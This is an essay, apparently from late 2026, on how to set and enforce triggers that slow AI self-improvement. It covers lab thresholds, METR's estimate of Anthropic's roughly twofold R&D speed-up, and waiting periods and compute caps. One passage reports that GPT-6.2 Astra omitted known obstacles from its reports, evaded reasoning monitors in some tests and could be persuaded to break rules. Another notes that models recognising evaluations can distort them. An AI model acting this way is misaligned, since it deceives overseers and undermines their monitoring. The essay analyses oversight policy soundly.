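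Anthropic revised this wording several times. In February 2026 it wrote of compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. This could mean doubling either the rate of capability growth or the productivity of researchers, so in April Anthropic specified capability growth. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows with a rough calculation that the two are very different. Capability grows through both computing power and better software. If each contributes half of the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to triple for the total to double. If computing power contributes only a third, software progress has to be 2.5 times as fast.

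Cotra allows for discovery being two to three times as fast. She assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better software. In her simple model, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so that speed-up takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the current gain in labour at about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold. Both figures are uncertain, but a trigger set at a doubling of researchers' productivity would have fired long before one set at a doubling of the pace of progress.

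Once Anthropic meets the threshold, it plans to have "eyes on everything" by recording critical development work and using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It also plans security research, systematic alignment assessments, and internal testing that finds more ways round its safeguards than its bug-bounty participants do. Outside reviewers would check its reports on these measures. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

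None of the measures that Zinner describes would stop a training run or keep a model out of capability research. An earlier version of the policy included a commitment to pause, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the April 2026 version, Anthropic says only that it remains free to pause when it sees fit. It has therefore defined a trigger in some detail without committing to pause when that trigger is met.

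OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. In the April 2025 version, a model reached High if it helped OpenAI's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer assigned to each of them would have in 2024. This level required stronger security. Critical meant fully automated AI research, shown either by a research agent better than human scientists or by a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At Critical, OpenAI had to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. That makes Critical much closer to a real brake than Anthropic's threshold, but it also takes effect much later. If the speed-up in progress doubled every six months, it would take about eight months to go from twofold to fivefold.

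GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI has released. Before staff used it more widely in Codex, the company's programming tool, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes these steps, which make the model's research work safer without preventing it. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High, although the two models scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index, so a brake tied to a general capability score could have treated both alike.

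Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind described its Frontier Safety Framework as exploratory when it published the first version in 2024. The September 2025 version sets two levels for machine-learning research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than the historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost. The framework recommends stronger protection against model theft at each level, with the strictest at the automation level. It also calls for a reasoned case that large-scale internal use is safe. The framework doesn't give a number for "substantially", so even an outsider with all of Google's data could not tell whether a model had reached the acceleration level.

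### How Anthropic ruled on its own threshold

Anthropic had to discuss its threshold with investors in the autumn of 2026 because it was about to sell shares. In its prospectus of 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it amended the document to admit that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though it still had not designated any current model as exceeding it. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold*, Anthropic also warned in the filing that faster research could produce new models before it had developed and tested safeguards for them.

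METR published its findings three days later. Anthropic had reported in August that AI-related indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of two. METR saw the private version of that report and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. That is less than two, but METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

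On 6 November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the threshold. She was giving her own opinion and had neither worked on METR's assessment nor seen the unredacted version. The public evidence only partly supports her, more as a forecast than as a measurement. METR's central estimate of the speed-up over the past year was 1.9, just short of two, based on benchmark scores that included unreleased models. But the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic expects, and METR found no strong evidence of a bottleneck that would hold progress back over the next year, though it had little confidence in this finding.

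Anthropic reached the same conclusion on 10 November, telling investors in a second amendment that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, it had written in the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's website. A few days before the amendment, co-founder Sam McCandlish had promised, in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces, that the company would publish its own analysis of where it stood against the policy.

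Anthropic based its ruling on a forecast, so outsiders need the forecast to check the ruling. The filing does not specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. Anthropic also removed forecasts for future models, among other evidence, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the material could help other developers speed up. This is a reasonable commercial and safety concern, but withholding the forecasts means that rivals could not rely on such a ruling if their own slowdown depended on it.

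After the ruling, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". By the end of the month it had announced the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait, which Amodei presented as voluntary experiments, according to Diario TI. A company with a working brake would have known the consequences before making the ruling.

### When the estimate straddles the threshold

None of the three frameworks specifies which part of an uncertain estimate the adjudicator should compare with the threshold, and METR's figures show how much depends on that choice. METR put the speed-up at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Suppose the brake engages at 2. The last column below assumes that the interval's width stays proportional to the central estimate.

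| Number compared with 2 | Value | Does the brake engage? | Central estimate needed to engage it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound | 1.5 | No | About 2.5 |
| Central estimate | 1.9 | No | 2.0 |
| Upper bound | 2.8 | Yes | About 1.4 |

If negotiators agree on "2x" without choosing one of these rules, the threshold could therefore be anything from roughly 1.4 to 2.5. They also need to decide whether to count the whole speed-up or only the part caused by AI. If AI caused 60% of the extra 0.9, counting only that part would give a figure of about 1.5. Under Anthropic's wording, the whole speed-up would count, because automation need only plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling.

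The choice of rule also changes what a developer gains by withholding data, because less data usually means a wider interval. Under the lower-bound rule, a company that hides its records lowers the bound and makes the brake less likely to engage. Hiding them under the upper-bound rule makes the brake engage sooner, which gives the company a reason to share them. Given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's report, this is a strong argument for the upper bound, at least for any response that a company can easily reverse.

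A more direct approach is to estimate the probability that the true speed-up exceeds 2, then weigh the harm from a false alarm, F, against the harm from a miss, M. If 1.9 is the median and the distribution otherwise follows the shape of METR's interval, that probability is around 40%. Engaging the brake has the lower expected harm whenever the probability is greater than F/(F + M). If a miss is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the brake should engage at any probability above 20%, so 40% is easily enough. If a false alarm is twice as harmful as a miss, the probability has to exceed 67%, and the brake stays off.

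People will disagree about F and M. A false alarm delays useful research, may give the lead to a rival that doesn't stop, and makes the next alarm easier to ignore. A miss may let models improve until people can no longer control them. But F depends on what the brake does. Mistakenly keeping a new model out of capability research for two weeks does far less harm than a mistaken open-ended halt, so it makes sense to require less evidence for the two-week pause. One trigger could start outside inspections when the upper bound crosses the line, a waiting period when the central estimate does, and a halt when the lower bound does. In the autumn of 2026, this design would have led only to inspections.

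### How much lead time a fast loop requires

Every trigger takes time to work, because the developer has to notice the change, somebody has to rule on it, and staff have to withdraw the model from research. METR thinks Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold by 15 July, but the company didn't rule on it until 10 November, almost four months later. Four months would bring eight months' worth of progress at twice the old pace, and more than three years' worth at ten times the old pace.

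The trigger can be set lower to allow for the delay. Suppose the brake should engage before progress reaches four times its old pace, and engaging it takes four months from when the trigger is reached. If the speed-up doubles every six months, it grows by a factor of about 1.6 during the delay, so the trigger has to be set at 2.5. If it doubles every three months, the trigger has to be about 1.6, which is below METR's estimate for October 2026. If it doubles every two months, it grows fourfold during the delay, so the trigger has to be 1, the ordinary pace of progress. No trigger based on the speed-up can then engage the brake in time, and the only remedies are a shorter delay or a limit that applies from the start.

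The best feature of Anthropic's wording is that it bases the trigger on expected acceleration, which avoids part of the delay. But forecasts are often wrong. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. An adjudicator who relied on that forecast would not have applied the brake.

Combining triggers helps only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose two triggers each miss 30% of real cases and raise a false alarm in 10% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If either one can engage the brake, together they miss only 9% of real cases, but false alarms rise to 19%. If both must fire, false alarms fall to 1%, but they miss 51% of real cases. A capability test and a safety test make a poor pair, because a model that recognises evaluations can distort the results of both. A speed-up measure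 and a test of human reviewers would be a better pair, because they rely on separate evidence, the pace of a company's progress and its reviewers' ability to find planted faults.

### Capability levels tied to safety progress

Amodei instead proposes legislation under which a qualified agency would set levels of capability, and developers could not train or deploy a model beyond a level unless safety had improved to match. He suggests CAISSI, a US government body that tests AI models, as the agency. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to a cap on computing power. That preference is reasonable, because such a cap would not limit gains from better software alone. His rule would also apply to steady progress, which would not set off a speed-up trigger.

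But Amodei gives no values, as Diario TI points out. The rule needs one for how capable a model may become and another for how much safety a developer must show before going further. The capability value is easier to set. Developers already use the Epoch index, and Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to measure capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Safety has no comparable score. A developer might improve its security against theft while its ability to monitor its models gets worse, and somebody would have to decide whether safety had improved overall.

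GPT-6.2 Astra shows how hard that decision could be. It was more capable than its predecessor and did about as well on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. But it was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, better in some tests at evading the monitors that read its reasoning, and in early tests easier to persuade to break its rules. OpenAI responded by adjusting which requests the model refuses and strengthening its monitoring and containment. Because Amodei's rule doesn't specify threshold values, an agency could have used it either to call this a clear case of capability outrunning safety or to accept the stronger safeguards as a matching improvement.

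Amodei has some reason not to specify levels yet. His essay calls the framework an "early outline", and any number he chose now might soon be out of date, as Anthropic's own 2018–2024 baseline was within months. An agency could revise the levels as its tests improved. But he could have given an example, such as the share of planted sabotage that a developer's monitors must catch before the developer trains a more capable model. Without any levels, nobody can tell whether his rule would have blocked every frontier model of 2026 or none. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic will also extend its own delay beyond January if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress, without giving a measure of what would satisfy it.

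Blocking a training run also requires a forecast, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. The agency would have to estimate the model's capabilities from smaller models or from its predecessor, and the developer would hold most of the data. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that developers could game the risk reports and tests that Amodei also wants to make compulsory. He says Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another for its real decisions. An agency that set capability levels would face the same problem if it had to rely on the developer's estimate of its next model's capabilities.

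## Measuring whether a trigger has been reached

An agency would depend less on a developer's own estimates if outsiders could examine the records behind them. METR examined such records at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, with what it called unprecedented access to internal data. Its assessment is the best evidence available on whether anyone can measure a speed-up well enough to base a trigger on it.

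### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. METR wanted to know whether the company's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

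According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the information METR saw included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency and the computing power it uses for training, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents, and each team's own reports of how much AI helped. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed in advance that excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to provide information in a few cases. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to take Anthropic's scores for them as given.

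### From benchmark scores to "twice as fast"

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company calls AECI. The index puts models that took different tests on a single scale, giving more credit for tasks that are harder for other models. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The later rate is about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

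| Basis of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 |
| The same, allowing for error in each model's score (95% interval) | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, and that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR assumes task difficulty is distributed. The assumption matters because a point on the index has no natural size. If the tasks at the top of the scale are further apart in difficulty than the index assumes, recent models have improved more than their scores show. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data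 about equally well. A negotiator who wants to write "2x" into an agreement therefore also has to specify how to calculate the index.

METR says the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of other developers.

Its overall judgement also applies only to "well-specified tasks", where the instructions are clear and somebody can grade the result. This includes fixing a program but not deciding which research project is worth a month of work. METR lists this as one reason why it may have overestimated the acceleration. It says it may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates appear to have risen further in recent months and AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects. Most of the METR staff on the project settled on a figure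 of about two.

### How unreleased models raised the figure

Anthropic had published two estimates in the preceding weeks. Mowshowitz reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the model's September safety document, put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than the Haiku figure because METR added newer models that Anthropic had not released. The three estimates do not show that the speed-up rose from 1.5 to 1.9 in six weeks, because the first was only a minimum and the last used more data.

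These were the three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which The Indian Express lists under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. They help distinguish a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Suppose a new model lands 6 points above an old trend of 15 points a year. If this was a one-off jump, models that arrive six months later will still be about 6 points above the old trend. If the trend has also steepened to 29 points a year, they will be about 13 points above it. The gap between the two cases is largest for the newest models, which outsiders can't see. Mowshowitz concedes that, from public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos was a one-time jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

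The unreleased models make that argument harder to defend, but they don't settle how large the lasting change is. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) refitted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. dprkay also noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as public models and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher, about three weeks' progress on the new trend. If they are versions of those public models, as dprkay suspects, they add less independent evidence than two separate models would.

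Brinsa reports that in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, but published that figure only in November, on the same day as its own estimate of 1.9. The two system cards, which came out after the August report, gave estimates lower than 1.97, but the estimates rest on different data, so the difference doesn't mean that progress slowed.

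### A slow baseline

A measured speed-up also depends on how fast progress was before. METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, and METR acknowledges that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist develops this into an alternative explanation for the whole result. Epoch AI estimates that the industry's best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. (Developers train these with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before they answer.) nostalgebraist points out that this acceleration was OpenAI's and that Anthropic had a similar one only in late 2025, so each company sped up once, by a factor of about two. If large-scale training of reasoning models explains OpenAI's acceleration, it might also explain Anthropic's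 later one.

This is a serious objection, because nobody credited AI research assistants with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024. But Anthropic had released a reasoning model in February 2025, eight months before its scores began to rise faster, so nostalgebraist's explanation works only if the company took months longer to scale up the method. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and disagrees mainly about what has kept progress fast since then. A new training method would make the line steeper once, whereas growing help from AI should make it steeper again as the models improve. METR's signs of recent further growth favour AI help as the explanation, but another year of scores would be much better evidence.

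### Separating AI's part from computing power

To find the cause, METR considered which inputs had changed. Anthropic used more and more computing power for training throughout the period, but this could explain a steeper line only if the growth had sped up. If training compute triples every year both before and after October 2025, it should contribute about as much to each year's progress after that date as before. METR examined the records and was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up.

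METR then had to consider other possible causes of the acceleration. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes METR's conclusion that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. The interviews suggested that AI might have sustained it by letting researchers try far more experiments, some of which they used to skip because each idea took a day or two to implement.

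METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. This is a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share. If the estimate is right, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase in pace, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

METR's statement about training compute does not cover the computing power that researchers use for experiments, however. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that the omission changes the answer. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

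labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and nothing else changes, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or 1.46. But each chip used for experiments also becomes more valuable, because there are more good ideas to test. If chip prices stay the same, it pays the company to double its research compute too, and progress then doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that gain and research compute for 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, this split gives AI a share of 44% and research compute 36%, with the remaining 20% due to other causes.

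Tadepalli argues from what Anthropic had reason to do, because the public report does not show how much research compute the company added. He also assumes that extra chips don't get more expensive as the company uses more of them. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, gives his calculation that AI's share would return to 80% only if the marginal cost rose about 2.5 times with each doubling of research compute. Chips were scarce in 2026, so the cost must have risen somewhat, though perhaps not that steeply. One of METR's interviewees also supports Tadepalli, saying that the researchers were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

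METR and Tadepalli could both be right, because "due to AI" can mean two things. In the example above, removing AI but keeping the extra chips would cut the pace from 2 to 2^0.45, or 1.37, while removing the chips but keeping AI would cut it to 1.46. Either removal eliminates more than half of the acceleration, because AI and the chips together add more speed than the sum of what each adds alone. And if the company bought the chips only because AI gave it more ideas to test, it might not have bought them without AI, and the pace would have stayed at 1. A trigger that counts only acceleration due to AI must specify how much research compute the company would have had without AI. Otherwise, a company close to the threshold can choose the definition that keeps it below.

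METR examined whether algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute or data would be bottlenecks over the next 12 months, and found no significant ones. It had little confidence in this result because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail. Tadepalli says experiment compute was no obstacle because Anthropic could buy more.

### What Anthropic removed and why

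METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR kept control of its conclusions and could tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

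Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off and said the company was still assessing it.

METR did not endorse this reasoning. It told readers that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and that the evidence it had seen often had several plausible interpretations. Brinsa complains that the public learned so little, and so late, about a model that may already have been helping to build its successor. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of access. He suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary, as the journalist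 Kelsey Piper had proposed.

McCandlish's argument is strong for anything that explains how Anthropic got faster, but weaker for totals. A rival would probably learn little from a figure for the growth of research compute, yet that figure would do much to settle the dispute over the 80%. The argument also doesn't justify withholding the evidence from readers who don't build AI and could keep it confidential, such as a congressional committee or a second evaluator.

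### The other instruments

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is the most direct measure of the handover from people to models. On this index, the share of research led by Claude rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and the index doesn't measure how fast research goes. If the 26% refers to the time that the work used to take, the whole job would go only 1.35 times as fast even if Claude did its part instantly. A doubling of speed would therefore have to come largely from AI's help with work that people still led, which is what Anthropic's staff told METR.

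The share of code that AI writes, over 80% at Anthropic in May, is easier to count but harder to interpret. If people wrote as much code as before and all of it were equally useful, a share of 90% would mean ten times the output. But in 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a guess that engineers would be less than twice as productive at that level, because AI makes it easy to generate large amounts of code with very little value. In a July note, METR (2026) wrote that how much more research a person does with eight times as much code depends on how much code matters compared with everything else. If coding takes up 40% of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the same project takes 65% of the time it used to, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. METR also raised the possibility that researchers write code of no research value because having a model write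 it is fun.

A training-code speed test, such as OpenAI's test of whether a model can cut the training time of a small language model, gives an objective result, but that result depends heavily on how optimised the code is at the start. The models METR tested on the NanoGPT speedrun started with highly optimised code and gained little. A large speedup on neglected code is therefore poor evidence that a model could do much for a frontier training run, where engineers have already made the obvious improvements. The test also doesn't involve choosing a goal, because the developer supplies it.

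Staff estimates produce the highest numbers. In October, Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold gain, twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. They voted with emoji reactions in informal Slack polls, and METR treated the result as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys.

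It is also unclear what respondents mean by such a number. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the essay that supplied Tadepalli's formula, Greenblatt proposes a strict interpretation of an earlier fourfold figure. The company would have to value its AI tools as much as having no AI but technical employees who could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. He considers a gain that large very unlikely. By his formula, four times the labour with the same research compute would speed up software progress by a factor of about 2.1, yet Anthropic wrote in a system card for Mythos that its overall gain was "well short of" two, which is another reason to doubt the figure. Surveys may still be useful for comparing one quarter with the next if the questions and respondents stay the same.

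Time horizons used to be the standard gauge of progress. METR gives a model tasks that skilled people have already completed and finds the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. This requires some tasks the model can do and some that are too hard for it. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, its horizon lies beyond the range of the test, and a few lucky or unlucky runs can change the estimate by many hours. By May 2026, METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, wrote for METR on 20 November that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". Longer tasks would help, but establishing how long each one takes means paying experts to work on it for days or weeks.

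Longer tasks would not answer Naam's criticism, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them, whereas real research is messy. He found that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete in the company's own research, at an 80% success rate, grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. His criticism also applies to AECI, which favours tasks that are easy to check. But Anthropic has not released records as detailed as OpenAI's, so he could use little or no data from the company, and his findings can't show whether its own research sped up.

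Perplexity, the measure that OpenAI proposed, changes gradually and has no pass mark that models soon reach. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that the company has published how its pretrained models improved on this measure and called on other developers to do the same. But a developer would have to measure perplexity on the same text every time and keep that text out of the training data. Perplexity also wouldn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, the source of much of the progress since 2024.

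### What a measuring routine needs

A speed-up trigger could use AECI or a similar measure, with the other instruments as checks. The rules would have to require scores for unreleased models, because the newest models are the best evidence of whether an acceleration is lasting. The rules would also need a common way to date models. The day a model becomes available to most of a company's employees works well, because it applies even to models the company never releases and marks roughly when a model can start to help with research.

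The baseline should be a number set in advance, such as 15 points a year on a named version of the index. A company that can choose the comparison period after seeing the results can make the speed-up look larger or smaller, and scores may shift when new benchmarks are added to the index. Negotiators could still argue about whether Anthropic's slow period is a fair comparison, but they would have to do so before anyone knew which baseline would trigger the brake.

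A fixed schedule would prevent a developer from measuring only when the result suits it. In the autumn of 2026, readings came with product releases, a risk report and an outside assessment, each with its own method. But very frequent readings would mostly record noise. If scores rose by 29 points a year instead of 15, a model released after three months would score about 3.5 points higher. Epoch's published interval for Gemini 3 Pro extends from 2.4 points below its score to 4.4 above, so a single new model could not show within a quarter that the rate had changed. A quarterly reading that uses all the models from the past year would be more reliable, though slower to respond to a sudden acceleration.

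Someone outside the company also has to read the data, because the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration that METR found in the private records. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR depends on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations. This gives it some independence, though it still needs the companies for access. Its assessment took 11 weeks, in which Anthropic would have made as much progress as it did in about five months at the old pace. Later assessments should be faster if the evaluators already know the data, as embedded evaluators would. The developer could keep its methods secret but should have no right to redact the speed-up, its interval or the list of models behind it. Anthropic let METR publish the speed-up and its interval in November, so it evidently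 did not think they would help its rivals.

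## Choosing what to hold back and for how long

Once a reading crosses the trigger, somebody has to hold something back, such as a new model, a training run, a supply of chips, the freedom of AI agents to work unsupervised, or a product launch. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a specified capability level. By this definition, a restriction works to the extent that it delays such AIs. Some restrictions that look drastic cause little delay, because most of the research continues while they are in force.

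### What each lever slows and what it leaves running

| Lever | What it slows | What it leaves running | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period before a new model does capability research | The new model's help with its successors | Research by people and older models; safety work | Call capability research safety work; make many small updates |
| Delay to the next large training run | The arrival of the next model | Small-scale research, with help from existing models | Save up improvements for the run; train an existing model further |
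| Cap on computing power for training | The largest training runs | Experiments and better algorithms | Get more out of each chip; divide the training among several companies |
| Cap on computing power for AI research done by AI | The number of machine researchers | Research by people | Run more efficient models; record agents' work as people's |
| Limit on AI research without human approval | Any project that needs a signature | Work that people lead | Approve without reading; bundle many experiments into one request |
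| Hold on public release | Customers' access, and misuse | The whole loop inside the company | No need to avoid it |

Delaying a large training run sets a developer back less than the length of the delay suggests. Anthropic continued small-scale research while it held back its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as in the data that Cunningham and colleagues used, six extra weeks of research let the run reach the same result with about 12% less computing power, so a run with the original amount would produce a somewhat better model. A year's delay would slow progress far more, because no new generation of models could help with research in the meantime. But the developer would then begin its next run with a year's worth of unused ideas, and capability could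 jump.

Better algorithms also weaken a cap on the computing power of training runs. At the same rate of improvement, a run at the cap a year from now would achieve as much as a run three times its size achieves today. To hold capability steady, a regulator would have to cut the cap by two-thirds every year. Developers could also run experiments on the chips the cap stops them from using for training, which would speed up the search for better algorithms.

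California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has recommended a cap that targets the loop more directly. It is not yet law, but under it the state could limit how much computing power a company uses to have AIs do AI research, as Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. If machines supplied nearly all the research labour, halving their number would slow software progress by about a third, according to the Greenblatt formula that Tadepalli used. But more efficient software lets the same chips run more machine researchers. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues estimate, the state would have to cut its cap to about a sixth of the original level within a year to keep the number of machine researchers constant.

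Requiring human approval limits progress to the speed at which people can read, even when chips or algorithms improve. Forethought expects that shortly after AI research is fully automated, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Suppose 100,000 agents each propose one experiment a day, and 100 people spend eight hours a day reviewing the proposals. If a proper review takes 15 minutes, they can approve at most 3,200 experiments a day, so at least 97% are held back. If they have to review every proposal, they can spend only 29 seconds on each. A company in a race will be tempted to rush the reviews, so the rule needs a check on their quality, such as planted proposals that a careful reader would reject.

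Holding back a model's public release does not slow the developer's own self-improvement loop. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, improve. Such a hold may slow other companies' loops a little. Some developers "distil" a rival's model by training their own on its outputs, which they cannot do if the model stays inside the company that built it. Lifland and colleagues argue that less capable American models would leave Chinese companies less to distil.

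### The waiting period

Amodei prefers a waiting period as the way to limit AI's role in building its successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that he accepts AI as an aid to development and wants the wait to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under the law he outlined on 30 November 2026, a developer could not use a much more capable model to advance later frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

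Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training "any model that advances the frontier", in Constantin's words, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones. Mynavi News reports that the company will still use the model for security and safety research during that time, once it has confirmed that internal use is safe. The wait also gives human researchers time to study the model, according to the same report. Amodei says the company may lengthen the period. According to The Straits Times, he argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting on the next generation.

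He compares the speed limit to the control rods of a nuclear reactor. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, opens with an animation of him lowering rods into a loop of automation. Each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. Control rods absorb some of the neutrons, so that on average each fission causes one more and the power stays level. Operators can push the rods in further to slow the reaction, much as an agency could extend the wait.

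The comparison overstates what a waiting period does, because control rods reduce how many new fissions each fission causes, whereas a wait only postpones the next round of improvement. A closer parallel is the small share of neutrons, under 1%, that emerge seconds after fission instead of immediately. These late neutrons don't stop the reaction from growing, but they slow it enough for operators to move the rods before the power surges. A waiting period can do the same for AI research, provided that somebody uses the time and has another way to stop the research if the new model turns out to be dangerous.

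METR spent 77 days on its assessment of Anthropic, which would fit into a wait of 90 days but not one of 60 or 14. Studying a single model might take less time than studying a whole company's progress, but designing new tests, running them and acting on the results in two weeks would still be a rush. A 14-day wait may not delay anything, because developers already test a new model before they let most staff use it. If those tests take two weeks, the model starts on research on the same day with or without the rule.

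A wait can also be measured as a handicap in capability. At Anthropic's recent pace of about 29 points a year on its capability index, a model that finished training 14 days ago is about one point behind the newest possible model, and one that finished 75 days ago is about six points behind. A single model's score has an error of several points, so the 14-day handicap would be hard to measure. If progress ran at ten times Anthropic's earlier pace, a 75-day wait would put a model about 31 points behind, which is more than the company now gains in a year. A fixed wait therefore holds back more capability as progress speeds up, which is desirable in a brake.

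### A worked illustration

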